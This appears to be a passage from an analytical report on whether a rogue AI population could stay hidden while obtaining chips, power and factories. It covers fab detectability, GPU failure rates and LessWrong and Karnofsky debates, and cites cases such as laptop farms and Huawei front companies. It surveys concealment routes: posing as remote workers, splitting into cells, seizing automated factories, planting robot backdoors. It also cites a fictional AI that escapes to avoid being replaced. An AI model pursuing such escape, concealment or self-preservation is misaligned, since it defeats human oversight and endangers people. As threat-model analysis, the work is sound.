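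Leading fabs are huge. TSMC said in 2022 that each of the eight phases of its Fab 18 in Tainan has 58,000 square meters of cleanroom, about 29 times the floor area of a 10 MW data center. CNBC reported in December 2024 that the company's first fab in Arizona would use 2.85 gigawatt-hours of electricity (an average of about 120 MW) and 4.7 million gallons (18,000 cubic meters) of water a day. An air-cooled data center needs very little water, but a fab has to rinse its wafers repeatedly. TSMC as a whole used about 19.65 million cubic meters of reclaimed water in a year, according to OneStop ESG, and that supplied only part of its operations.

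TSMC used about 28.76 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *TSMC’s renewable energy gap is putting Taiwan’s AI chip advantage at risk*. That is an average of nearly 3,300 MW. TrendForce (2025) reports that TSMC uses about 9% of Taiwan's electricity and that its supporting systems use more power than its chipmaking tools. So a fab with only a few tools would probably still draw a lot of power.

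These totals are higher than what AI chips alone require, though. The Taipei Times (2025) reports a Greenpeace estimate that AI chipmaking in Taiwan, which accounts for a large part of the world's supply, used 375.8 gigawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 43 MW. A secret fab that made only AI chips, and far fewer of them, might draw less power, but it would still need the cleanroom, the water and the EUV machines.

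### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone because she thinks the term "artificial general intelligence" has become too vague. Her full definition includes the chips, power plants, factories and robots that would let the AIs make copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to repair the power grid and the buildings to keep running. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, make wafers, etch chips and build new power sources, and later find substitutes for whatever ran short.

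Cotra's definition depends on what exists, not only on what AI could do in principle. If AIs could run power plants but humans still ran them, the population might not qualify. Cotra thinks a population that meets the definition might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. She expects chip companies to automate their own work as soon as they can, because it would be profitable.

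In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate how soon AI could do without humans. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, sees less than a 10% chance of this within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Much of their disagreement is about robots. Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, perhaps tens of thousands, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra leans toward thinking the main problem is their software, which AI progress could fix fairly quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough, especially the hands. He worries even more about repairs, since a robot that goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out isn't worth buying. Even with a good prototype, he thinks it would take 10 to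 20 years to produce hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable robots. He cites sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere when he tried them six years earlier and still haven't.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AIs on much of this knowledge by then, and that smarter AIs could work out the rest by trial and error. Lee's example is a good argument that an AI that seized a fab tomorrow would struggle to run it, but the argument is weaker if AIs have already worked in fabs for ten years.

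Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and Lee doesn't dispute it. For an AI population in hiding, how fast that number falls may matter more than when it reaches zero. Cotra asks whether a few thousand people doing unskilled work, with cameras on their heads and instructions in their ears, could be enough. Lee thinks not, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile. But he expects AI to be able to direct a society of willing humans a decade or more before robots can replace them.

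In Cotra's main scenario, companies automate the chip supply chain openly, for profit. Neither she nor Lee describes a secret industry, though she mentions that AIs could achieve this automation partly by manipulating or coercing people, perhaps in secret. She also raises a route without humanoid robots, in which a superintelligent AI directs laboratory work that leads to tiny self-replicating machines. Such machines might not need a large factory, in which case they would escape most of the searches described so far. There is no evidence yet that anyone could build them, and Lee thinks it could take decades.

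### How long existing chips would last

A population that got no new chips would shrink as its old ones failed. If it loses the same fraction every year, the share still working is:

remaining share = (1 − yearly loss)^years

With a yearly loss of 9%, 52% would remain after seven years.

The 9% comes from Meta's Llama 3 training run, mentioned earlier. TrendForce reports that faulty GPUs caused 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions and faulty memory caused another 72. That is 220 failures among 16,384 chips in 54 days, or 9% a year. (The published figures don't quite agree. Data Center Dynamics also gives the 148 as 30.1% of the total, but 30.1% of 419 is 126. The rate would then be 8%.)

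An interruption is not a dead chip, however. The table shows how much the answer depends on what counts as a failure.

| Data | What it counts | Yearly loss | Half remain after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, all 419 interruptions | Any unexpected stop | 17.5% | 3.6 years |
| Meta, GPU and memory faults | Stops blamed on the chip | 9% | 7 years |
| Titan, as *GATE* reads it | Average life before failure | 30% | 2 years |
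| Titan, individual GPUs | First serious fault | 4% to 6% | 11 to 17 years |

The first row is based on the rate of one failure per 50,000 hours that Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* derives from the same training run. The rate is meant for estimating how often training stops, so it includes every interruption, even those that a restart would fix.

The last two rows describe Titan, a supercomputer that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a failure rate of 0.3 a year because Titan's GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. That rate is hard to believe for all the GPUs, because *SSH-Net* (2026) records far fewer failures. Of 19,319 GPUs, 1,127 lost their connection to the host computer and 3,093 had a serious memory error, a total of 22% over the life of the machine. The average of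 2.8 years may cover only the GPUs that failed. The table assumes that the GPUs spent four to six years in service, which gives a loss of 4% to 6% a year.

Even these faults don't always mean that a chip has to be replaced. *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes them as errors that can lead to replacement. But a chip that staff removed before it failed would be counted as still working, so the true loss could be higher.

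The claim that AI chips last "three years at the most" has much weaker support. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traces it to an anonymous Google architect quoted by a pseudonymous investor, and points out that over 95% of the GPUs in the coolest part of the Titan supercomputer were still working after three years. Google says it has run some of its own AI chips at full use for eight years, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which date from 2020. These statements are hard to reconcile with a three-year limit, though they come from companies and are not failure statistics.

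GPUs in the Titan supercomputer lasted longer near the bottom of the cabinets, where the cold air came in. If a rogue AI population cut back on cooling to make a hidden site less visible, its chips would probably fail sooner.

### Faults that a restart can fix

Most faults in a data center are temporary. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers two and a half years of errors on Delta, an American research machine with 1,168 GPUs. Each server was available 99.5% of the time. Staff could clear many errors by resetting the GPU or restarting the server, which software can often do remotely. The GPUs also repair some memory faults themselves by switching from the faulty row to a spare. When a GPU runs out of spare rows and keeps reporting errors, staff replace it.

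Faults can still last a long time if nobody is watching. One memory error on Delta lasted 17 days because no monitoring system triggered a reset. An AI population should be good at this sort of monitoring and could reset most chips without human help.

Permanent faults are rarer. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), which describes the Chinese company DeepSeek's cluster, reports that faults in the links between pairs of GPUs were several orders of magnitude more common than other hardware faults. Some of the rarer faults mostly required returning the GPU to the manufacturer. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that a more recent Meta training run on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, 78% of them due to hardware. At that rate, the 200 servers that run 10,000 copies would have an interruption about every two days. Automated systems handled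 many of the interruptions in Meta's run.

The bigger problem may be that two dead chips can disable a whole server. In the earlier example, a model takes up 500 GB of a server's 640 GB of memory. With seven of its eight chips working, the server has 560 GB, which is just enough to run the model, but with six it has only 480 GB. If 9% of chips fail each year, half of the servers would have fewer than seven working chips after about 2.4 years, although 80% of the chips would still work. At 5% a year, it would take about 4.4 years.

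A human technician could combine the working parts of several broken servers, so the population would shrink only as fast as its chips failed. This could extend the useful life of the hardware from two or three years to about seven. A population of small models would need this help much less, since each chip could run a model by itself.

Repairs also bring outsiders in. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a platform that ran training jobs on around 2,000 AI chips, where the time to repair a server depended mainly on when the outside service company could come. A hidden owner could give up the warranty and throw away broken chips. If it sent one back, the manufacturer could look up the serial number and see who had bought it.

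An old stock of chips would also fall behind everyone else's. Epoch AI reports that sales of computing power are growing 2.5-fold a year. If that rate held for seven years, which is doubtful, sales would grow more than 600-fold while the hidden stock shrank by half. Better software would still let the surviving chips run more capable models than they did at the start.

### Could a chip plant stay hidden?

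Koopmanschap and Barten consider a plant for making frontier AI chips too complex and too large to build in secret, and they expect this to remain true for the coming years. They also think governments could halt the production of new chips altogether if necessary, because there are so few fabs, packaging plants, memory makers and suppliers of EUV machines.

They argue this only briefly and don't estimate how large a plant would have to be before somebody noticed it. But the small number of EUV machines is enough to make the argument persuasive. ASML sold 44 of them in 2024, to a handful of customers. Tom's Hardware (2025) names the three fabs where TSMC began a program to save energy on its EUV machines in September 2025. ASML knows where its machines are because its own engineers install and service them. An owner who bought one through a front company would have those engineers in the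 building for months.

The best counter-evidence comes from China. In August 2023 Bloomberg reported a warning from the Semiconductor Industry Association that Huawei was building a network of chip plants under the names of other companies. According to the association, Huawei had acquired at least two existing plants and was building at least three more. Bloomberg had already reported in October 2022 that Huawei was supporting another company, PXW, which was run by a former Huawei executive and was building a plant near Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen. The US government restricted exports to PXW that December.

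In 2025 the Financial Times used satellite images to show three chip facilities built since 2022 in the Guanlan area of Shenzhen. It linked all three to Huawei, which denied any connection to the companies running two of them.

Huawei allegedly concealed its own role for a year or two, but nobody hid the building in any of these cases. Journalists and competitors worked out Huawei's role from the executives' careers, the investors, the equipment orders and the location. The executives of a plant that belonged to a rogue AI population would not have worked for the owner before, so their careers would not reveal the connection. But the plant would need thousands of experienced staff, in an industry where people know one another.

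A secret project to build an EUV machine is stronger evidence that chip technology can be hidden. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese scientists had completed a working prototype in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. Former ASML engineers built it, and at least one of them worked there under a false name, with an identity card in that name. The machine filled nearly an entire factory floor. It could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that. A government therefore kept one machine secret while it was being built and for most of a year afterwards. A rogue AI population would not have state protection, and it would need the rest of the fab as well.

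Less advanced plants are easier to hide. Google made its first AI chip, in use from 2015, with an older process that needs no EUV machines. Chips like that do much less computation per watt, and they would still need fast memory to run large models well. Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret fabs to become feasible as the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities falls. But they add that a fab would still be larger and easier to detect than the data center it supplied, so searchers would lose track of small data centers first. A rogue AI population therefore has a good reason not to build a fab. If 1,600 chips are enough, it can look for them among the roughly 20 million that the biggest designers had shipped by late 2025.

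### Factories that don't know their customer

TSMC makes chips that other companies design. Its fabs are easy to spot, but outsiders don't normally see who ordered which wafer, and TSMC itself may know only the company that signed the contract. US rules have effectively barred it from supplying Huawei since September 2020. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC chip inside. Reuters reported that the chip matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese designer, and that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. According to the allegation reported earlier, front companies had by then obtained more than 2 million chips for Huawei.

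TechInsights could examine the chip because Huawei used it in a commercial product. A rogue AI population would not need to sell its chips, so nobody could take one apart until they had found the data center. TSMC would still have a record of the order, and that record would reveal more than most, because a chip designer sends TSMC the complete design.

Ordering a custom chip has other drawbacks for a secret customer, nearly all of which it could avoid by buying finished servers. TSMC starts making the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before, according to Epoch AI. The customer would also have to pay for a design team and compete with Nvidia for packaging and memory.

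Contract manufacturing may be more useful for equipment that is tracked less closely, such as power supplies, cooling parts or robot components. A factory may know little about what its parts are for, as an older case shows. From December 2002, a Malaysian company called Scomi Precision Engineering shipped metal parts to a trading company in Dubai. Scomi said it understood that they were for the oil and gas industry, but they were centrifuge components for Libya's secret uranium program, ordered through the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Authorities found the parts in October 2003, in crates with Scomi's name on them, after diverting the ship to Italy.

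The factory had operated openly, and the crates were easily traced to it. American and British intelligence services had been watching Khan's network for years, so they knew which ship to stop. An inspector who had only visited the factory would have seen an ordinary machine shop making precision parts. An expert can recognize centrifuge parts by their unusual shape, but a metal rack for a rogue AI's servers would look like any other rack.

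### Remote workers and the houses that held their laptops

North Korean IT workers are the best-documented example of people earning money from legitimate companies while hiding who they are. They apply for remote jobs under stolen or borrowed American identities, and UN experts estimated in 2024 that they earned between $250 million and $600 million a year. A rogue AI that sold its labor would be in much the same position, because its employer would also see a name, a face on a screen and finished work.

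Employers often send new staff a laptop, which has to go to a plausible address. The workers therefore paid Americans to receive the laptops, keep them switched on and let the workers log in from abroad. Investigators call a house used this way a laptop farm. Christina Chapman ran one in her Arizona home. According to the Justice Department, a stranger had approached her on LinkedIn in 2020 and asked her to be the "U.S. face" of their company. The scheme involved 309 American companies and brought in over $17 million. The FBI found more than 90 laptops when it searched the house in October 2023.

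The table compares her case with others in which the customer or the worker was not who they seemed to be.

| Case | Time before discovery | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge parts from Malaysia | About 10 months from the first shipment | Intelligence services watching the buyer |
| TSMC chips in a Huawei processor | Unclear | An outside company took the product apart |
| Chapman's laptop farm in Arizona | 3 years | An FBI search |
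| Matthew Knoot's laptop farm in Nashville | About 13 months | An FBI search |
| A fake engineer at KnowBe4 | Less than a day after the laptop was in use | Malware on the laptop |

In 2024, KnowBe4, a security training company, hired an engineer after four video interviews and a background check. He passed the check because he was using a real person's identity. The company caught him because his laptop began loading malware as soon as he received it, and its security team cut the laptop off about 25 minutes after the first alert. If he had only done his job, he might have lasted as long as the workers behind Chapman's laptops.

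Those workers mostly did their jobs, which is probably why so many companies kept paying them. But each false employee also left records outside the company. Employers reported the wages to the tax authorities, so real Americans appeared to owe tax on money they never earned. Dozens of laptops from unrelated companies went to the same house, which a parcel company might have noticed.

Once investigators knew the pattern, they found more laptop farms quickly. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected farms in 16 states. In the same announcement, it described a scheme that ran from 2021 to 2024 and used several shell companies, whose websites and bank accounts made the workers look like staff of real American businesses. Schemes that nobody has discovered may have lasted longer.

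A rogue AI population could hold far more jobs at once than a team of human workers, and it could avoid company laptops by freelancing on its own machines. It would still need accounts to receive the pay. If an employer insisted on sending a laptop, the AIs couldn't physically collect it, so they would have to recruit somebody like Chapman. She pleaded guilty in February 2025, and a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison that July.

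## Does the need to produce force a rogue AI population into the open?

The need to produce would probably force a rogue AI population into the open only if it tried to build its own chip industry while people still ran most of the economy. A plant for advanced chips is harder to hide than a data center, and it takes years to build. But a rogue AI population could survive for a long time without such a plant, and it could do great harm without producing anything.

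The claim that production would expose it has four premises:

1. Lasting power needs productive capacity.
2. Productive capacity is large and visible.
3. People who see it will recognize that it belongs to the AI.
4. Once they recognize it, they will stop it in time.

If all four premises are true, people will find and stop any rogue AI population that seeks lasting power. If any premise is false, the argument fails, although people might still catch the population some other way. Suppose someone gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the argument would probably fail even though each step is likely to hold.

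### Testing the premises

Many groups stay powerful for decades without making the things they depend on. Drug cartels buy their trucks and phones, and small countries import most of their machinery. A rogue AI population could buy its chips in the same way, but it would then depend on its sellers. At the 9% yearly loss estimated earlier, a population that couldn't replace its chips would lose about half of them in seven years. It would therefore need its own productive capacity to stay powerful after humans stopped cooperating, but it may never need a factory if it can do what it wants within ten years.

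The premise that productive capacity is large and visible is convincing for today's chips. The best objection is that companies designed the present supply chain to be cheap, and an AI that didn't care about cost could use a simpler one. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the example of electron-beam lithography, which draws patterns on a chip with a beam of electrons. Its machines can draw finer patterns than EUV machines and are much easier to build, but they are very slow. Byrnes describes a world in which everyone has died, so the AI has no need to hide, and he imagines it making up for the slow speed with millions of machines in warehouses that cover square kilometers. One square kilometer is about 17 times the cleanroom area of a single phase of TSMC's Fab 18, so this industry would be simpler than today's but even easier to see.

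Byrnes also points out that brains exist, so it must be possible to grow computing devices from common materials. Nobody knows how to do this, and it has little bearing on the next few years.

People may also see a factory without recognizing whose it is. Syria's reactor at Al Kibar was visible from space for years before analysts knew what it was, and a rogue AI population could hide its ownership of a factory behind a front company. This would be hard to do with a chip plant today, because the plant needs thousands of experienced staff, some of whom would ask questions or talk. It will become easier as companies automate, because a factory with few workers and an AI manager will then look normal. So by the time an AI could run such a factory, which it could not do now, people will be less likely to recognize whose it is.

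Whether people would stop the population in time depends on how quickly it grows while they decide what to do:

growth during the response = 2^(response time / doubling time)

If a rogue AI population used factories to double every two years, it would grow by about 19% in the six months a government might take to act. If it spread as software and doubled every three days, it would grow about 1,000-fold in a month. A slow response is therefore much less dangerous when the population has to build factories to grow than when it can copy itself.

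Governments might also recognize the threat and hesitate. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that an AI population could acquire enough weapons and human allies to make attacking it too risky. He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can quickly go from peace to fighting. A commenter replied that an AI takeover, unlike a revolution that divides people, would give them a reason to act together because it would harm nearly everyone. But the commenter admitted that humanity's record of cooperating on global problems is far from perfect.

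The argument is therefore strongest against a population that builds its own industry in today's world. The table lists five ways a population might avoid doing that.

| Route | How it avoids the argument | What people could still see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying small | It needs few chips | Rented or hijacked machines, network traffic | It falls behind other AIs |
| Buying from the human economy | Other people produce what it needs | Payments and deliveries | Sellers can stop selling |
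| Seizing automated factories | The factories belong to someone else until the end | The factories, but perhaps not the plan | It may have to wait for decades |
| Operating openly | Its hosts protect it | Almost everything | The hosts can change their minds |
| Relying on destruction | It needs much less plant | A small laboratory, or very little | It may destroy its own support |

### Staying small

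The main debate about this route took place on the discussion forum LessWrong, beginning with Segerie's *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024), which concerns AIs that can acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to attempts to stop them. Segerie thinks there may be no way back once such an AI is loose and can adapt well enough, because it could spread again if it survived in just one place, and shutting down the internet to stop it would eventually starve cities. He also expects a kind of natural selection, in which the copies best at surviving become more common. If AIs can hide successfully and resist shutdown, he puts the chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60%.

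Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, was not convinced. He argued that such AIs would have to live at the fringes of society and constantly fight off people trying to find them, while improving as fast as the leading AI companies with far less computing power. If they grew large enough to spend large sums, they would have to fool the police as well. He thought that more AI labor would mean more exposure, and that it was hard to stop crimes that raise money but relatively easy to stop an AI from paying for computing power. He made an exception for superintelligent AI, which he thought could do all of this.

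Hjalmar Wijk, then at the research group METR, replied that it might be quite hard to shut down every rogue AI at around human level, even with a concerted global effort. Large numbers of chips are untracked, and some sellers ask few questions. Another commenter had just rented three servers, each with eight H100s, without an identity check. On the earlier assumptions, these could run 150 copies. Wijk suggested that a population could split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with enough AI labor to arrange its own security. He compared them to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which governments have found very hard to eliminate.

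Ngo and Wijk disagree mainly about what makes a cell easier to find. A simple model shows why this matters:

cells next year = cells now × (1 − share found) × (1 + new cells per survivor)

If investigators find half of the cells each year, each surviving cell has to create one new cell to keep the population steady. If they find 90%, each survivor has to create nine. Ngo thinks the share found rises as the population grows, which would eventually stop the growth. Wijk thinks the share depends on how each cell behaves, so each of 200 careful cells might be no easier to find than each of 20.

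Eliminating the last cell is much harder than keeping the population small. Suppose there are 200 cells and investigators have a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that they find all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Links between the cells would make finding all of them more likely, as with scattered data centers.

The comparison with insurgencies is only partly reassuring for the AI. Connable and Libicki studied 89 insurgencies for the think tank RAND in 2010 and found that modern ones last about ten years and that the government's chances may improve slightly over time. But many insurgents have a sympathetic population or a safe neighboring country. An AI cell in a rented office has neither, though it has no families to worry about and can store a copy of itself elsewhere.

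Wijk conceded that he did not expect rogue AIs to get even 5% of the world's chips, and he thought their situation would worsen as governments handled new chips more carefully. He also said that a takeover would probably require much more capability or many more resources. So small rogue populations could be hard to eradicate, as Wijk argued, and still not matter much, as Ngo argued.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that rogue AIs might matter anyway, because they would not slow down with everyone else if governments slowed AI development that had become dangerous. He guessed that powerful AIs in the wild might make a serious slowdown about 20% less likely to work. Ngo answered that governments able to agree on such a slowdown could probably also cut off most rogue AIs. Greenblatt thought cutting them off might be considerably harder than agreeing to slow down. An AI company is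 easier to stop than a scattered population of AIs because it has employees and an address.

Since 2024, new attack software has made it more plausible that a small rogue AI population could survive. Guan and colleagues explain that older computer worms such as WannaCry exploited a fixed set of weaknesses, so defenders could stop them by patching those weaknesses. The same approach would not stop a worm that can look for new weaknesses on each machine.

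In a LessWrong discussion in 2026, some participants argued that better AIs working for the defenders would soon repair most weaknesses, leaving small rogue models with only the machines nobody cared about. A commenter who works in cybersecurity doubted that most companies would use such AIs, and estimated that at least two in three companies could not withstand a moderately skilled attacker for more than a few weeks. The estimate allows for the fact that the commenter's customers had often just been hacked, but it is still one person's impression. Even so, poorly defended machines seem likely to remain common for years, because many organizations don't even use the simple scanning tools they already have.

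### Buying from the human economy

A population that wants to grow has to earn or steal money. At the earlier prices, a server running 50 copies costs $20 an hour, so each copy has to earn only 40 cents an hour to cover its share of the rent. That looks easy for an AI that can do skilled office work.

*The Agentic Clusterfuck*, an essay about a future full of AI agents, argues that a lone rogue AI would find it very hard to support itself. Once AI labor is plentiful, any company that needs another worker can start one for less than it costs the rogue AI to keep running. Crime would not help much, because cartels and hostile intelligence agencies would dominate that market with their own AIs. Governments might even supply criminal AIs of their own, with restrictions that limit the damage.

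The argument is easier to see as a formula:

profit per hour = price of the work − cost of computing − cost of hiding

If competition drives the price of AI work down to the cost of computing, an honest AI company breaks even and a rogue AI loses whatever it spends on hiding. One reply to Segerie similarly argues that companies will let their own AIs earn money, rent servers and start new copies long before an AI can do this alone, and will take most of the profitable opportunities first.

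These are good reasons to doubt that rogue AIs could grow quickly in a mature market, but for now a population could support itself in at least two other ways. It could pose as human remote workers, as the North Koreans pose as Americans, and charge human wages. A wage of $40 an hour would cover the rent of 100 copies. This works only while employers pay much more for people than for AIs. The population could also draw on savings. Running 10,000 copies costs about $35 million a year, so $300 million in stolen cryptocurrency would last more than eight years.

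Rogue AIs that mostly work for money are also the most common kind in *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025), a fictional scenario that branches off from *AI 2027*. They make up 70% of rogue AIs in November 2026 of that scenario. They spend most of their earnings on more computing power, and many also send some to the people who first released them. Ånestrand still calls them rogue because those people can no longer control them. When governments require cloud providers to check their customers' identities, the providers object because rogue AIs have become profitable customers.

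A rogue AI population that buys what it needs doesn't have to build factories that could expose it. But it can't easily become independent by buying, because it needs chip makers and power companies to keep operating and to keep selling to customers they can't identify. If governments began to track every new chip, the population would have to rely on older hardware or steal chips.

### Waiting for automated factories

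Cotra and Lee both expect companies to automate production openly, though they disagree about when. A patient AI population could wait for them to do so and then take over the factories. Searches for unexplained buildings would not help, because every factory would have a known owner, a permit and a legitimate purpose until the AIs seized it.

In Karnofsky's main scenario, AIs spread through the economy, mostly behave well, and wait for an opportunity to act together. Some might persuade or deceive people into manufacturing robots with hidden back doors that let the AIs take control later. The AIs have to hide their intentions, and evidence of those would come from testing the AIs and monitoring their work.

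The route poses a serious problem for a rogue AI population already outside human control, because other AIs would be running the factories. The rogue population would have to persuade them to join it, break into the factories' control systems, or replace their software with its own. The factories' AIs might report it instead. Karnofsky assumes that AIs would cooperate against people. When commenters asked why AIs from different developers would share goals, he replied that similar training might make them similar.

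The wait could also be very long. If self-sufficient AI is ten years away, which Cotra thinks is more likely than not, a population that lost 9% of its chips a year and replaced none would still have 39% of them. If it is 50 years away, which is Lee's median estimate, the population would have less than 1%. It would therefore have to keep buying or stealing chips while it waited, which would risk discovery.

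AIs inside a company may have even less time, because the company can replace them. In Ånestrand's scenario, the most advanced AI learns in October 2027 that its developer plans to replace it with a safer model. It escapes to preserve itself, before robots could support it, and people find out.

If AIs did try to seize factories, they might succeed before governments could respond, because copying new control software to a thousand factories could take only hours. Keeping the factories would be harder, because people could cut off the electricity, block the roads or stop supplying parts, unless the AIs also controlled power plants, transport and mines. A partly automated economy might therefore be a poor target, even if many of its factories needed no workers.

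### Operating openly

A rogue AI population might not need to hide if a company, a government or enough ordinary people wanted it to continue. It would still be rogue if its hosts protected it but could not direct it. Searchers might know exactly where it was and who hosted it, and still be unable to do anything about it.

Karnofsky's 2022 essay is the best-known account of how an AI population could get such a safe place. He calls it an "AI headquarters", meaning property where AIs can run servers and factories without anyone shutting them down. Human allies might buy or rent it for them, so that on paper it would belong to people. AIs might trick a company into thinking they were doing its work while they used its servers for their own purposes. They might also make a deal with a government. From their headquarters, the AIs could make money, buy more computing power and build weapons, until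 other countries hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small states today.

Karnofsky bases his population figures on Cotra's earlier work. He assumes that around 2036 it takes 10³⁰ operations to train a human-level AI and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run one. The computing power used for training could then run copies for:

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

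That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year. He adds that a huge population could fit in a relatively small space, perhaps underground. At the 270 watts per copy estimated earlier, 300 million copies would need 81,000 MW today, which nobody could hide underground. If chips became 1.6 times as efficient every year for ten years, the copies would need about 740 MW. That is still more than seven times the power at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider a data center difficult to conceal. A headquarters of this size would therefore have to rely more on protection than on secrecy, while one with a million copies, which would need about 2.5 MW with the same chips, might be able to rely on secrecy.

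A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum accepts that a takeover is plausible but doubts several of the steps. It argues that hundreds of millions of new AI workers would be hard to organize, and that many of their inventions would take years to become useful because new products need prototypes, materials, trials and permits. Turning profits into more chips or power plants would also take time and require human involvement. These objections support the view that production slows an AI population down.

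However, the same reply describes an easier way for rogue AIs to get a headquarters. If the United States and China saw advanced AI as a military necessity, they might build hardened research sites with their own power supplies and isolated, fiercely loyal staff. AIs that turned against their owners would already be inside, and outsiders might not notice when the site stopped serving the government. The government would already be protecting the AIs from its rivals, so nobody would need to persuade it to do so.

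Byrnes compares the political problem to the rise of Stalin, who gained control of the Soviet Union without superhuman intelligence, and asks why people should be better at stopping an AI than they were at stopping him. Another LessWrong commenter replied that Stalin took years, already held a powerful office and used a state that others had built. This suggests that an AI might also succeed by making itself useful to an existing institution and gradually gaining influence. The AI would then need to hide very little hardware, and much of what it did could be legal.

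Ånestrand imagines more popular support. In early 2027 of his scenario, many countries make it a crime to help rogue AIs, but some welcome them as extra labor. A movement for AI rights includes several hundred thousand rogue AIs and a few million people, and 20% of the public thinks AIs should have legal rights. A large movement also opposes AI, and some of its protests draw more than 50,000 people. No real country has offered a rogue AI shelter, so these numbers are guesses. But a government under sanctions might plausibly tolerate a population that offered it skilled labor, much as North Korea shelters the hackers who work for it.

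A host can withdraw its consent, and if it knows where the servers are, it can cut their power. It may also demand more control than the AIs will accept. A population could reduce this risk by finding several hosts who distrust one another, or by keeping hidden copies elsewhere.

### Destruction without production

A rogue AI population that wants only to cause or threaten harm may need few production facilities of its own, and cyberattacks require none. Two historical weapons programs, one run by a small group and the other by a large state, suggest how long a capacity for physical attacks can go unrecognized.

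Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, began a chemical weapons program in 1993 and built a plant at its compound near Mount Fuji. In June 1994 its members released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto, and eight people eventually died. The police first suspected a local man who had reported the attack and whose wife was among the victims. Neighbors of the compound complained about fumes that July, and by the end of the year the police had found chemical traces nearby. On March 20, 1995, the group attacked the Tokyo subway and killed at least 13 people. The police had already been planning a raid on the compound, and they carried it out two days after the attack.

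The group had about two years from the start of the program to the raid. Investigators had detected and identified something and begun to connect it with the group, but they acted just too late. People noticed the chemical plant even though it fit in one building and was far smaller than any chip factory. The group's legal status as a religious organization probably made the police more cautious than they would be with a warehouse whose owner they could not find.

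Biopreparat was a Soviet organization that developed biological weapons under the cover of civilian medical research. The government set it up in the early 1970s, around the time it signed a treaty banning such weapons, and it grew to tens of thousands of staff at dozens of sites. Western governments were suspicious, especially after an anthrax leak from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that believable. Western intelligence learned the scale of the program only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

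Biopreparat kept its huge scale secret for about 15 years, which shows that even large facilities can stay unrecognized when they resemble legitimate ones, in this case drug factories and research institutes. But a closed country and a secret police protected Biopreparat, and a rogue AI population would have neither. Aum Shinrikyo is the closer comparison because it operated in an open country whose police could search its buildings.

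Neither case shows that mass destruction is easy. Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and years to work, but its attempts to use biological weapons apparently killed nobody. A rogue AI would also need people or robots to do its laboratory work. It might plan much better than the group did, and fewer people would need to know the purpose of the work. It is very uncertain how much this would reduce the chance of discovery.

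### Would the AI destroy its own support?

A rogue AI population that depended on human industry, as today's AIs do, could destroy itself by successfully attacking humanity. If the people who ran the power grid died or fled, data centers would lose power once their backup fuel ran out. Chips in storage would last longer but would be useless without electricity.

Byrnes disputes that this would destroy an AI population. He asks readers to imagine that everyone dies at once, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, a chip connected to a solar panel, and two robots that the AI controls remotely. Solar panels can last 30 years, and the AI could collect more panels and chips from empty houses and data centers. Each additional chip would run another copy of the AI, and the robots could repair each other and build new ones from spare parts. The AI could not make new chips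 for a long time, but no one would be left to put it under time pressure.

The other LessWrong commenter at first expected the machines to stop working within weeks or months without human supply chains, and guessed that AIs would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots. After Byrnes pointed out that his example did not rely on the grid, the commenter accepted that the AI could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

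Electricity is a small problem at this scale. A server with eight H100s, which might run 50 copies, uses about 13.5 kW including overhead. At the earlier average of 40 watts per square meter, it would need about 340 square meters of solar panels, somewhat more than the area of a tennis court, plus batteries for the night.

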